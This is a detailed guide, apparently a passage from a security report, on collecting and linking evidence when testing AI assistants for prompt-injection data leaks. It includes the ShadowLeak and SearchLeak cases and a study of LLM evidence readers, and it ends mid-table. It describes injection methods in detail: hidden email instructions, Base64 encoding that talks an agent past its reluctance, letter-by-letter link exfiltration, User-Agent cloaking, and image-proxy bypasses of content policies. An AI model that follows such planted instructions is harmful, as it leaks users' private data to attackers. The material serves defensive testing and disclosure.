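A scanner that reads only the planted email has no access to the private marker, so it can visit only the address as written. This is why the two markers in each run are useful. However, a scanner might also check the assistant's finished answer, which contains the complete image address. The private data would then reach the attacker's server through the scanner instead of the victim's browser. The report would have to describe that different route, and blocking images in the browser might not stop the leak.

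Testers can cause false hits themselves. A tester might copy the finished address from the browser to inspect it and open it by accident, or paste it into a message to a colleague, whose chat program fetches a preview. Either way, the server receives the private marker. Nobody should handle the finished address during a run.

The tester should run the control as many times as the attack. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a single control run would show no leak 80% of the time even if the planted text made no difference. The tester should also alternate the two kinds of run. If all the controls ran on Monday and all the attacks on Tuesday, an overnight update to the product could explain the difference.

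### Limits on testing

The two-account design also keeps the tester within most vendors' rules. Microsoft's Security Testing Rules of Engagement cover its AI services. In them, Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts or trial tenants (separate areas of the service, each belonging to one organisation) to test whether data can cross between them. Researchers may also try to get round an AI system's restrictions, but they may not touch anyone else's data or systems without explicit permission. The rules are part of the bounty terms in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026.

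A finding may qualify only if the tester used the right type of account. Microsoft's consumer Copilot programme requires a personal account. Copilot in Outlook, the closest real counterpart to the fictional mail assistant, came under a separate programme that required a work or school account. Microsoft ran that programme only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, for participants in a hacking event. Both programmes ask testers to include the string "MSOBB" in the account name where possible, to mark it as a security research account.

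A tester may still come across a stranger's data. In the mail example, the assistant might return a hotel booking that the tester never wrote. The booking could be made up, or it could belong to another customer. The tester should stop there rather than ask the assistant for more to find out which. Microsoft tells anyone who accidentally accesses such data to stop immediately, notify its security team, delete the data and acknowledge the access in the report. Other companies have similar rules. The broadcaster TV4, for instance, requires researchers to stop testing and report at once if they encounter user data.

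Deleting the data destroys what may be the best evidence of a serious leak. The tester can still give the vendor the time, the conversation's ID and a general description of what appeared, and the vendor can look up the rest. A planted marker avoids this problem because the tester owns the leaked data and can keep it.

The test should also prove no more than the claim needs. One booking reference on the receiving server is enough to show that a stranger can extract data from a private message. Making the assistant send the whole mailbox would add little to the proof, and Microsoft prohibits any use of a vulnerability beyond the initial proof of concept, including listing internal files and extracting secrets. If the tester wants to claim that the attack also reaches archived mail, a second marker in the archive is enough.

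This limit conflicts with the need for repeated runs, because a strict reader of the rules could treat the twentieth run as going beyond the initial proof of concept. Microsoft also wants researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they identify it, and it forbids automated testing that generates excessive traffic. Yet its bounty terms require researchers to verify their findings before submitting, and a single success is weak verification when the model's behaviour varies.

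Testers can reduce the conflict by doing some of the control runs first, so less remains to do once the attack succeeds. They can also report early and complete the evidence later. Microsoft may pay part of a bounty for a report without a working exploit, and may add to it if the exploit follows within 90 days.

Before a longer series of runs, it is safest to ask the vendor in writing. Microsoft promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms, and it treats asking first as a significant factor in judging good faith. This promise doesn't bind other companies, so if the attacker's account is with a different mail provider or the receiving server is rented, the tester has to check those companies' rules as well.

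## Capturing traffic and other records

A capture point is a place where a tester can record an attack, such as the browser or the receiving server. No single capture point covers a whole leak. In the mail example, the browser can record the image request but not the search of the mailbox, which happens on the company's servers. The tester should start recording at every point they can access before the first run, because most of these records can't be recreated later.

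### Why screenshots and transcripts are weak

A screenshot shows only what was visible on the screen at one moment. If the mail assistant's answer contains an image one pixel wide, the screenshot looks the same whether or not the browser requested the image. Most applications also hide their tool calls or reduce them to a line such as "Searching your mail". Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the words on a page before taking a screenshot.

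Many applications display an answer while the model is still generating it, and some replace it with a refusal if a filter flags it. The final transcript then contains only the refusal, even though the browser may already have requested an image from the original answer.

Attackers can also make the transcript look harmless. In the Cursor case, according to Willison, the planted support ticket contained instructions for the assistant to mention only a timeout that had since been fixed. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes an attack in which the user sees an ordinary summary of a website while the attacker's access log records the user's personal details.

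Screenshots are still useful for showing what the victim saw and had to click. A continuous screen recording is better because it also captures text that appears briefly.

### Records on the user's device

A browser's developer tools list every request that a page makes. The tester can export this list as an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which records the address, headers, timing and response of each request. In the mail example, the HAR file should contain the request to the receiving server with the booking reference in the address.

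The browser records network requests only while the developer tools are open, and loading a new page can clear the list. WPO365's *Create a HAR file with sensitive data* recommends starting with an empty log, turning on "Preserve log" and disabling the cache. With the cache on, the browser may reuse a saved copy of an image instead of contacting the server.

An entry in a HAR file doesn't always mean that data left the browser. Websites can tell the browser to load images only from certain servers, and a request blocked for this reason may still appear in the file without a normal response status, so the tester should check the status as well as the address. HAR files are also plain text, and GitLab's *Create HAR files* notes that any text editor can change them, so a triager shouldn't accept one as the only proof of a leak.

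An intercepting proxy is a program, such as ZAP or Fiddler, that sits between a device and the internet. The tester installs the proxy's certificate on the device so that the proxy can decrypt and record the traffic. A proxy can record traffic from desktop and phone apps, which a browser's developer tools can't. Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* warns that such recordings contain every detail of the requests and responses, including any passwords.

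Some apps do not connect through a proxy because they accept only their own vendor's certificate. Proxies can also alter or resend requests, and a resent request may look like one the application made. The tester should leave these functions off during a run.

The recording needs to include the full request, whichever tool makes it, because a list of server names can make a leak look like normal traffic. In the Claude attack that Embrace The Red described, the file went to Anthropic's own API, and only the access key tied the upload to the attacker's account. In January 2026, Willison wrote about a similar problem in Superhuman, an email product. Its assistant sent the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's Google Form, which is hosted on docs.google.com.

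The tester should also save the streamed response, meaning the pieces of the answer in the order the server sent them. A HAR export sometimes leaves the body of a streamed response empty, so the tester should open the file to check. The proxy's copy may be more complete.

The page state is the structure the browser has built from those pieces at a given moment. It can differ from the stream because code on the page may remove an image address before the browser acts on it. Finding the marker in the stream shows that the application sent it to the browser. The page state shows whether an image element existed, and the network record shows whether the browser requested the image. The page changes as the answer arrives, so the tester should save its state at least twice, once while the answer is appearing and once after it stops changing.

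### Records inside the application

Only an application trace can show what happened between the user's question and the answer. A trace is a set of timed records, called spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. Whoever runs the application, usually the vendor or the deployer, can produce one.

A trace may still lack the content that would prove a leak. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what software should record about language models:

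| Operation | Normally recorded, where available | Recorded only if someone switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Requested and returned model names, token counts, response ID, conversation ID | System prompt, messages, model output, tool definitions |
| Document search | ID of the data source | Search query, list of documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name, call ID, type of any error | Arguments, result |

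A default trace might show that the mail assistant searched the mailbox and opened a web page, but it would not contain the page's address or the booking reference. Under the conventions, software "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. This is a reasonable privacy rule, but it means a vendor can have traces that are complete under the standard and still be unable to confirm a leak.

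Turning on content capture doesn't guarantee an exact copy either. The conventions allow software to shorten messages and a developer's own code to modify the content before it is stored in the trace. Either change could remove a marker that the model did receive. The record of a document search only has to include an ID and a relevance score for each document, so it may not contain the planted text. If someone later edits the document, the ID will lead to the wrong version. The conventions' section on streamed pieces of an answer contains only the word "TODO".

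Developers can instead record the content in a separate event, described in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. This event is also optional, and some programming languages don't support it yet. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* still describes content capture as opt-in.

A developer who doesn't want to keep private text can store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends this for tool calls in privacy-sensitive systems. In a leak test, if the tester has the complete arguments of the call, the vendor can hash them in the same way and look for a match. But searching the hashes for the marker alone finds nothing, because the hash of a web address doesn't resemble the hash of a string inside it.

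### The conversation identifier

A reporter who can't see the vendor's trace can help the vendor find it by supplying the conversation's ID. In Microsoft's consumer Copilot, the chat command "/id" returns the ID, and Microsoft asks reporters to include it in the steps to reproduce. The command is best entered after the run, so it doesn't become part of the test. In a product without such a command, the ID may appear in the page's address or in the recorded traffic. Asking the assistant for the ID in ordinary words is risky, because the model may make one up.

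A conversation ID does not show whether data leaked. It may cover dozens of messages, so the reporter should also give the time of the relevant one. If the assistant's maker uses another company's model, that company may be able to find the exchange only by a response ID, which the maker would have to supply.

### The receiving server's log

The receiving server holds the best evidence that data left the application. At minimum, its log should contain the time, the sender's IP address, the full URL requested, all headers and the request body. Many web servers don't log the body or most headers by default, so the tester has to change the settings. If a hosting service forwards requests to the server, the logged IP address may be the hosting service's.

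The log doesn't identify the person or conversation behind a request, and it may not identify the program either. Programs normally give their name in the User-Agent header, but anyone can copy a name, and some agents use an ordinary browser's. When Willison had ChatGPT visit a page that displayed the visitor's headers, the User-Agent header named Chrome. He could tell the visitor was ChatGPT only because another header contained ChatGPT's web address.

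That request also carried a digital signature, which is much harder to fake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests and that website operators can check the signatures with OpenAI's public keys. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft standard, would let other automated visitors identify themselves in a similar way.

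A valid signature doesn't necessarily cover the leaked data. In Willison's example, the signature covered the server name, the request method, the path and the Signature-Agent header, but not the query string (the part of a web address after a question mark). A dishonest tester could therefore add a marker to the query string in the log without invalidating the signature. Changing the path would invalidate it, so data in the path is better evidence.

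The tester should save the public key with the request, because a triager who looks for the key months later may not find it. Willison's signature was valid for one hour on 4 August 2025. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a key file that lists the key for that signature with an expiry date of 8 August.

Even a signature that covers the marker shows only that ChatGPT made the request. The tester could have typed the address into the chat and asked ChatGPT to open it. Ruling this out requires a record of the conversation.

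| Capture point | What it shows | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser archive (HAR file) | Requests from the page, with timing and responses | Anything on the provider's servers; requests made before recording began | Blocked requests may look like completed ones; anyone can edit the file |
| Intercepting proxy | Traffic from browsers and many apps | Traffic from the provider's servers; apps that reject the proxy | Altered or resent requests can look original |
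| Streamed response and page state | Text and images that the user's final view may omit | Tool calls that the application doesn't send to the browser | An address in the text may never lead to a request |
| Application trace | Model calls, searches and tool calls | By default, the content of all three | Shortened or modified text can lack a marker that the model received |
| Conversation identifier | Which conversation the vendor should look up | Everything that happened in it | A model may invent one |
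| Receiving server's log | What arrived, and when | Which conversation sent it, and why | Visitors can copy another program's name |

### ShadowLeak

In September 2025 the security company Radware published an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers material for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* gives the publication date as 18 September. The attack worked when the user had connected Deep Research to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

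Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the attacker sent the victim an email whose HTML contained instructions that could be invisible to a human reader. Another message in the mailbox contained an employee's name and address. When the victim asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages. It then used its browsing tool to open a URL on the attacker's server, with the employee's details in the path.

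This was a service-side leak from OpenAI's servers, so it would not have appeared in a HAR file from the victim's browser, a proxy log from the victim's computer, or the company's firewall and monitoring logs. In a case like this, a clean network log doesn't show that the company's data is safe, and a triager would be wrong to reject the report because the request was missing from the victim's HAR file.

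The receiving server's records could show when a request arrived and that its path contained the employee's details. The researchers had put those details in the mailbox themselves, so they could check them against the original message. The sender's network address could support the claim that the request came from OpenAI, since vendors publish the address ranges their web fetchers use.

The log could not show which ChatGPT conversation had produced the request, or whether the agent was following the planted email or an instruction the user had typed. A recording of the session could show what the user had typed. Only OpenAI could confirm from its records which emails Deep Research had retrieved, what text the model had received and which tool calls it had made, including any that failed. Google might have had a record of the connection reading the mailbox, but the later web request didn't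 pass through Gmail.

The researchers could see only part of the agent's work. They learned which tools it had by asking it, and Deep Research displayed some of its reasoning, which helped them understand what it was doing at each stage. Such text can help investigators decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the tool call because the model generates it.

#### Why a search for the name would have failed

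The data arrived in Base64, a standard way of writing any data using letters, digits and a few symbols, which anyone can decode. According to Radware, the agent would not put the raw personal details in a web address, but it did include them in encoded form when told that encoding would protect them. The model encoded the details before the request reached the software that opened web pages, so the software handled only a string with no obvious meaning.

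Searching the server's log for the employee's name would have found nothing. A planted marker has the same problem, since Base64 turns k7q2m9x4tb3z into azdxMm05eDR0YjN6. Searching for the encoded marker may also fail. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so if the agent adds a single letter in front of the marker, the groups shift and all the encoded text changes. It is safer to decode each long string that arrives and search the result. Base64 is also case-sensitive, so the tester needs an exact copy of the request. Software that converts addresses to lower case would damage the data.

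In earlier attempts, the agent sometimes contacted Radware's server without including any personal details. Anyone who logged only the number of visits would have counted these as leaks.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version the next day. By Radware's account, OpenAI fixed the problem in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it on 3 September. The acknowledgement is important evidence because only OpenAI could check the steps that Radware couldn't observe. Infosecurity Magazine's article relies on Radware's account and adds no separate test.

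### Saving what the agent received

A web server can send different pages to different visitors, so opening the same address later may not show what the model read. Ayush Paul used this in his July 2026 attack on Claude. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the server sent the hostile page only to visitors whose User-Agent header contained "Claude-User", the name Anthropic's web fetcher uses. Anyone who checked the site in an ordinary browser would not have seen the hostile page.

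Anthropic had tried to prevent leaks by stopping the fetcher from opening addresses that Claude made up. The fetcher could still open addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul's site had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by following these links one letter at a time, and the server recorded each request.

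One line from that server's log would therefore prove very little. The tester needs the whole series of requests in order, and the pages that offered the links. Tencent repeated the attack in a local test with a fake website and its own agent. The test targeted access keys instead of names, so Tencent added digits and a hyphen to the 26 letters, for a total of 37 characters. If each link reveals one character, leaking the twelve-character marker from the mail example would take twelve requests.

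Copying the fetcher's name isn't a reliable way to imitate it either. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what popular websites send to a browser and to a program that differs only in its User-Agent header. Each page was fetched several times as a browser to see how much it changed on its own. Of 4,705 sites, 74% sent the same page to a program using the name ChatGPT-User, 5% sent an altered page and 21% refused.

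Many of the refusals depended on whether the request came from the real fetcher. The researchers tried to open 180 pages that had refused a program calling itself Claude-User, this time with Anthropic's real fetcher, and it retrieved 77% of them. A triager who copies the fetcher's name may therefore get an error page where the real agent got the full text.

News and advertisements change constantly, so a page that differs on a second visit doesn't prove that the site targets AI agents. Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison would flag 7.2% of sites by chance. Their main survey found only four sites with text that was written for AI systems and missing from the browser's copy. Deliberate targeting therefore seems rare on popular sites, but Paul's case shows that an attacker can easily do it on their own site.

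A tester who runs the website should save every response the server sends, together with the request that prompted it. The page's source files aren't enough if the server generates pages on request. If someone else runs the site, the best copy is the tool result in the application's trace, provided the developer turned on content capture. Otherwise the provider may have the only copy. An assistant asked to repeat the page generates new text, which may omit or change the planted instructions.

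For an email attack, the tester should export the original message, including its headers and HTML, from the victim's mailbox. The copy in the attacker's sent folder may differ because mail systems can change a message in transit. A screenshot or printout would not show white text on a white background, and forwarding the message can rewrite its code.

### Keeping records that others can check

The times in each record come from the clock of the machine that made it. If the receiving server's clock is two minutes slow, the marker can seem to arrive before the victim asked the question. The tester should synchronise every machine they control with a network time service and record times in Coordinated Universal Time, to the millisecond if possible. Requesting a test address before and after the run shows whether the browser's and server's clocks agree.

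The tester should also write down the product's version, the model's name and every setting that could affect the result. For the mail assistant, these include whether it could open web pages, use saved memories and load images. Browser extensions matter too, because an ad blocker might stop the image request. If the application provides both the requested and the returned model name, both are worth keeping, because the requested name may cover several versions of a model. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept both in their study of agent logs, *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*.

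As soon as the run ends, the tester should save the original files, hash each one with a standard method such as SHA-256, and work only on copies. Changing even one character in a file changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that the file hasn't been altered since it was hashed. It doesn't prove that the file was authentic, because a tester can edit a HAR file before hashing it. Sending the hashes to the vendor immediately at least limits the time available for editing.

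*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) suggests chaining the entries of a growing log by hash, so that each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link. The log's owner could still rebuild the chain, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest hash.

#### Removing secrets

Raw recordings can contain session cookies and tokens, which prove to a server that the user has already logged in. Anyone who copies one may be able to use the account without a password. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the login company Okta reported that an intruder had reached support files associated with 134 customers, some of them HAR files containing session tokens. Cloudflare's *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* describes how the intruder obtained Cloudflare administrators' tokens this way.

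According to Posit's *What is a HAR file?*, Chromium-based browsers have left the Cookie, Set-Cookie and Authorization headers out of exported HAR files by default since version 130. The Chromium project added a setting that lets users include them. The default export may still be unsafe to share because, as GitLab warns, tokens can also appear in URLs and request bodies.

Removing too much from a capture can weaken the evidence. Session cookies can help show that the attacker and the victim used different accounts, and Posit's support engineers usually need the removed headers to diagnose a problem. For a leak test, the tester can keep a full export private and prepare a second copy for the report, replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as "victim session 1", so the triager can still see which requests belonged together. The planted markers and the times should stay unchanged.

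The redacted copy needs its own hash because it no longer matches the original. The tester should list what they replaced. They should also log out of both accounts, which normally makes the recorded sessions unusable. If the vendor needs the full file, the tester can then send it through the vendor's private reporting channel.

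## Linking the records from planted text to received data

Suppose the tester of the fictional mail assistant has saved the planted email, the browser's HAR file and the receiving server's log, and nobody disputes that all three are genuine. A triager can still ask how anyone knows that the email led to the request. The answer depends on record bindings, which are preserved links, such as shared identifiers, that show which record another record refers to.

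### Attack chain, evidence chain and chain of custody

An attack chain consists of weaknesses in the product. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes a "chain", in which one weakness directly creates the conditions for the next, from a "composite", in which all the weaknesses must be present at once and removing any of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. Many LLM leaks that reporters call chains are closer to composites. The mail assistant's page loads images from any server whether or not the model follows strangers' instructions, so neither weakness creates the other. A tester can therefore remove one weakness and check that the leak stops.

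An evidence chain needs at least one record for each step of the attack and a link from each record to the next. It can have gaps even when the attack succeeded, because the data may have passed through a server that kept no log.

NIST's glossary defines *chain of custody* as a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why. NIST also lists an older definition of "chain of evidence" with nearly the same meaning, so a lawyer or forensic examiner could misread "evidence chain" in a report as chain of custody.

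For a leak test, the custody record can be a few lines long. The tester might record exporting the HAR file at 14:10, hashing it at 14:12 and sending it to the vendor at 15:00. This record does not show whether the email caused the request.

### Why two genuine records can be unconnected

Suppose a hostile email reached the victim's mailbox at 9:00 and the victim's browser contacted the attacker's server at 9:05. That order is consistent with the assistant following instructions in the email, but also with the victim clicking a link in it or the assistant following a different email. More accurate clocks wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the hostile email arrives before the contact in all three.

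Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general form of this problem. They consider an agent working on several tasks for the same user, and ask whether its logs show which action belongs to which task. The logs contain the events *E*, the recorded causal links between them *R*, and each event's attributes *a*, such as its time and tool. If *T* is the true assignment of events to tasks and nothing in the logs records it, then logging amounts to a function

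F(E, R, a, T) = (E, R, a)

that drops *T*. Two different assignments therefore produce identical logs, and no amount of analysis can recover the right one from the logs alone.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report, all within a short time. Grouping these five events by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace identifier gives five. Another example doesn't work because grouping its events by trace and by tool gives the same result, but the paper's proof doesn't depend on it. In simulated logs of an agent reading from several tools in parallel, matching events by time left a median of 169 possible groupings.

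Mishra and Sharad propose attaching a task identifier to each action when it happens. Software between the agent and its tools adds the identifier, so the agent can't make one up, and marks an event as "unknown" if the identifier is missing. In their small trial, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to nearly all tool calls. The overhead would rise in a large deployment, but these figures suggest that it would be practical for a vendor to keep records linking actions to tasks.

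A task identifier still can't show that planted text caused an action. If the user asks for a summary and a hostile email makes the assistant send out a booking reference, both actions carry the identifier of the user's request. Mishra and Sharad say that determining whether an injection caused an action is outside their system's scope.

### SearchLeak, link by link

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026, details the one-click Copilot flaw that Microsoft had catalogued as CVE-2026-42824. It describes three weaknesses, each in a different part of Microsoft's systems, so no single log would cover the whole attack.

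The first weakness was in the web address of Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page. One part of the address was meant to hold a search query, but Copilot treated any text there as instructions. An attacker could use that part to instruct Copilot to find an email and put its title into an image address. The victim only had to click the resulting link, which led to a genuine Microsoft page.

The second was a matter of timing. To make Copilot's answer safe, Microsoft's software wrapped it in code tags, which tell a browser to show the contents as plain text. It did so only after Copilot had finished the answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the wrapping took effect.

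The third weakness let the attacker bypass the page's content security policy, which lists the servers from which the page may load images. The policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, which has an image-search feature that fetches an image from any address a visitor submits. The image link in Copilot's answer therefore pointed to Bing and included the attacker's address, which Bing's servers then fetched.

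A complete evidence chain also has to show that Copilot read the private email. Varonis doesn't count that access as a weakness, since the product is meant to search the user's mail.

| Link | Record that would prove it | Test that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The web address supplied the instructions | The address the browser opened, a screen recording of the click, and the prompt Copilot received | Open the same page with an ordinary search query in the address |
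| Copilot read the private email | An audit record that lists the email | Take the marked email out of the mailbox |
| The image request left before the answer was safe | The streamed response, the timed request in the HAR file, and the page state before and after the wrapping | Make each piece of the answer safe before the browser displays it |
| Bing fetched the outside address | The browser's request to Bing and the receiving server's log | Point the image directly at the receiving server, which the page's policy should block |

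As with any control run, the tester should repeat the unchanged attack alongside each of these tests.

#### The instructions and the mailbox search

Microsoft marks each message in its Copilot audit records as either a prompt or a response, so instructions that arrive through the search field may appear as the user's prompt, as if the victim had typed them. In that case, the browser's record of the address is the best evidence that someone else supplied them. The tester also has to show where the victim got the link, for example by exporting the message that contained it.

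Microsoft also sets a flag in its audit records when it detects prompt injection in a file, email or other resource that Copilot opened. In SearchLeak, the instructions were in the web address, so the absence of a flag on the email would be weak evidence that no injection occurred.

The same audit records are more useful for the mailbox search. They list the emails and files that Copilot accessed, with identifiers for the prompt and response, and Microsoft can include an identifier for the whole conversation. An administrator could use the records to show that Copilot opened the marked email while answering a particular prompt.

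The audit logs wouldn't show that the email's title went into the image address. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's guide to investigating AI incidents warns that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text" and directs investigators to other Microsoft tools, including Purview eDiscovery, for the text. The investigator has to retrieve the response there and use the message identifiers to match it to the audit record.

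#### The race with the safety step

The cleanest test of this link is to change when Microsoft makes an answer safe, and only Microsoft can do that. An outside tester can run a weaker test by reopening the finished conversation with the browser's cache disabled. If the browser makes no new request to Bing, the finished answer is probably harmless, and the leak happened only while the answer was still arriving.

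The order of events matters more here than their exact times. A record would prove the link if it showed a live image on the page, then a request to Bing, then the image wrapped as text. Screenshots of the answer before and after the wrapping show that the page changed, but not when the request was sent.

#### Why the receiving log points to Bing

The last request came from Bing's servers, so the receiving server would log Bing's network address. The log would contain nothing about the victim's computer or Microsoft account.

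Anyone can submit an image URL to Bing, including a dishonest reporter. A request from Bing with what looks like a private email's subject line in its path therefore shows only that someone gave Bing that URL. Confirming that the request came from a Microsoft IP address wouldn't show who submitted the URL, because the IP address would be Microsoft's whoever did.

A tester can use a unique marker to link the planted text to the received data. If the tester puts k7q2m9x4tb3z in the title of a private email, the same string should appear in the exported email, the streamed response, the browser's request to Bing and the receiving server's log. Finding it in both the exported email and the server log rules out coincidence, but the tester could still have typed it into Bing by hand. The streamed response and the browser's request are evidence against that. A vendor that doubts those records too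 can run the blind test with its own marker.

The tester can also check Bing on its own by submitting an address with a fresh marker to the image search, without involving Copilot. If the server at that address receives the marker, Bing fetches outside addresses whatever the model does. Microsoft would then need to fix the third weakness separately, even if Copilot stops following instructions in links.

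### What Varonis published and left out

Varonis's post best supports the step in which the image request was sent before the answer was wrapped to make it safe. The post includes screenshots of the answer before and after the wrapping and a video of the attack. For the last step, the receipt of the data, Varonis prints one line from a log of received requests. The path of that request contains an email title with the security code 847291.

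That line has no timestamp, network address or headers. Elsewhere in the post, Varonis uses a placeholder name for the attacker's server, so the line may be an illustration rather than a real log entry. Even if it is real, a six-digit code is a weak marker. Varonis also doesn't report the number of attempts or describe any control runs in the text of the post.

Varonis argues that every part of the attack was necessary. Without the instructions in the address, the attacker couldn't put an image in the answer. Without the delay, the wrapping would have made the image harmless, and without Bing, the page's policy would have blocked the request. This is convincing as an account of how browsers work, but the text doesn't describe the researchers removing any part and seeing the leak stop.

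Varonis also claims more in the post than its worked example demonstrates. In the example, Copilot leaks the title of an email. Varonis lists calendar entries, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files as exposed too, because Copilot could search whatever the user had permission to see. That inference is reasonable, but to prove it, a reporter would need a separate marker in each place.

Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw, but its public record doesn't describe any of the links between the planted text and the received data. On 4 June, eleven days before Varonis's post, Microsoft published detailed ratings that listed confidence in the report as "confirmed" and the existence of exploit code as "unproven".

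Microsoft's record and Varonis's post also need evidence to connect them, since the record doesn't mention links, images or Bing. Varonis cites the CVE number, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft's advisory credits the Varonis researcher Dolev Taler. It is therefore very likely that both describe the same flaw. The Next Web's article describes the attack but reports no test of its own.

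Microsoft's confirmation is strong evidence that Varonis found a real leak, and the post gives a coherent account of how it worked. A triager who had only the post would still lack the records that connect each step of the attack to the next, though the private report to Microsoft may well have contained them.

### Why a correct guess is not a supported finding

In October 2026 Yun and colleagues tested what happens when investigators have the right records but not the links between them. They used saved runs from the simulated bank in AgentDojo, a public test suite in which agents carry out tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them.

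GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash acted as agents. The researchers asked each agent to write a short explanation before every tool call and to list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a saved record.

The researchers picked 96 runs by a fixed rule, half of them without any attack. They ignored whether an attack had succeeded, since they were studying the records and not the attacks. Sixty-four runs contained a suitable action, such as a payment, with a value to trace, such as an account number. For each one, a reader had to answer three questions:

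1. Did the value appear in the user's real request?
2. Which earlier outside records contained the value?
3. Which of those records had the agent cited?

Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the labels that the agent cited, and *m* the table, so that *m*(*b*) is the record that label *b* refers to. The answer to the third question is

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

that is, the records that both contain the value and appear among the agent's citations. Without *m*, a reader usually can't work this out. There are exceptions, for instance when no earlier record contains the value or when the agent cited nothing. Of the 64 cases, 36 had an answer without the table and 28 needed it.

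In one case, an agent read a bill containing an account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3". The table shows that "in-3" was the bill. Claude Sonnet gave this answer both with and without the table, but it was a supported finding only with the table. Without it, the answer was a guess, though a natural one, because the bill was the only earlier record that contained the account number.

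#### How the two readers did

The readers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each received the tool log and the agent's explanation for every case, once with the table and once without. In the 28 cases that needed the table, they answered the third question as follows:

| Reader | Table supplied | Correctly declined to answer | Supported correct answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
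|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in some other way. An answer can be wrong without adding an unsupported claim, for example by leaving out one of several sources.

Without the table, Sonnet correctly located every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. The problem was that it then stated which record the agent had cited, although it had no way to determine this.

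About 85% of Sonnet's unsupported claims were correct, as were 57% of Luna's. A reader could not have told Sonnet's 22 correct answers from its four wrong ones. Guesses are also less reliable when there is more than one plausible source. This can happen in a disputed leak, where the answer matters most. For example, a genuine invoice and a planted email may contain the same address.

Agreement between readers doesn't solve this. In 11 of the cases, both models gave the same answer and it matched the full record, but neither had the evidence for it. Two triagers who read the same incomplete report could likewise independently reach the same correct conclusion without the evidence for it.

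#### What the table changed

Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of justified answers to the third question from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Declining to answer counts as justified when the evidence is missing. The number of answers that agreed with the full record rose much less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. The table mostly added evidence that others could check for answers the models had already guessed correctly.

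When the 13 banking tasks were weighted equally, the gain was about 32 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 15 to 51) and 14 points for Luna (95% interval 0.3 to 30), so the gain for Luna is uncertain.

The researchers also tried replacing labels such as "in-3" with random ones, in case the numbering encouraged guesses. This cut Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 in the 28 cases, but Sonnet still made 26.

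An earlier experiment on the same cases suggests that the agent's explanation encouraged the readers to guess, even though it didn't supply the missing link. When the readers had only the tool log, both declined to name a cited source in all 64 cases. When they also had the agent's explanation and its labels, but still no table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28.

Even with the table, each reader gave unjustified answers in 15 of the 64 cases. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels made no mistakes, and it declined to answer whenever the table was needed but missing. A triager can do the same with a text search and the table. If a language model writes the summary, someone should use this method to check each link it reports.

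#### Limits of the study

All the cases came from one simulated bank and 13 tasks, and each model answered only once under each condition, so some differences may be due to chance. Yun and colleagues chose Sonnet as the second reader after seeing Luna's results, and no human investigators took part. Because the researchers removed the table deliberately, the study shows what can go wrong when a binding is missing, but not how often real products lose one.

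A label in a table can point to the user's request without containing its text, yet Luna sometimes answered the first question when that text was missing. A vendor has to keep both the identifiers and the records they refer to.

### Joining the records for the mail assistant

In the first run of the mail test, the planted email contained the address marker w5d8r1hn6yc0 and the private hotel confirmation contained k7q2m9x4tb3z. The full evidence chain for that run would look like this:

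| Step | Record | Binding | Rival explanation without the binding |
|---|---|---|---|
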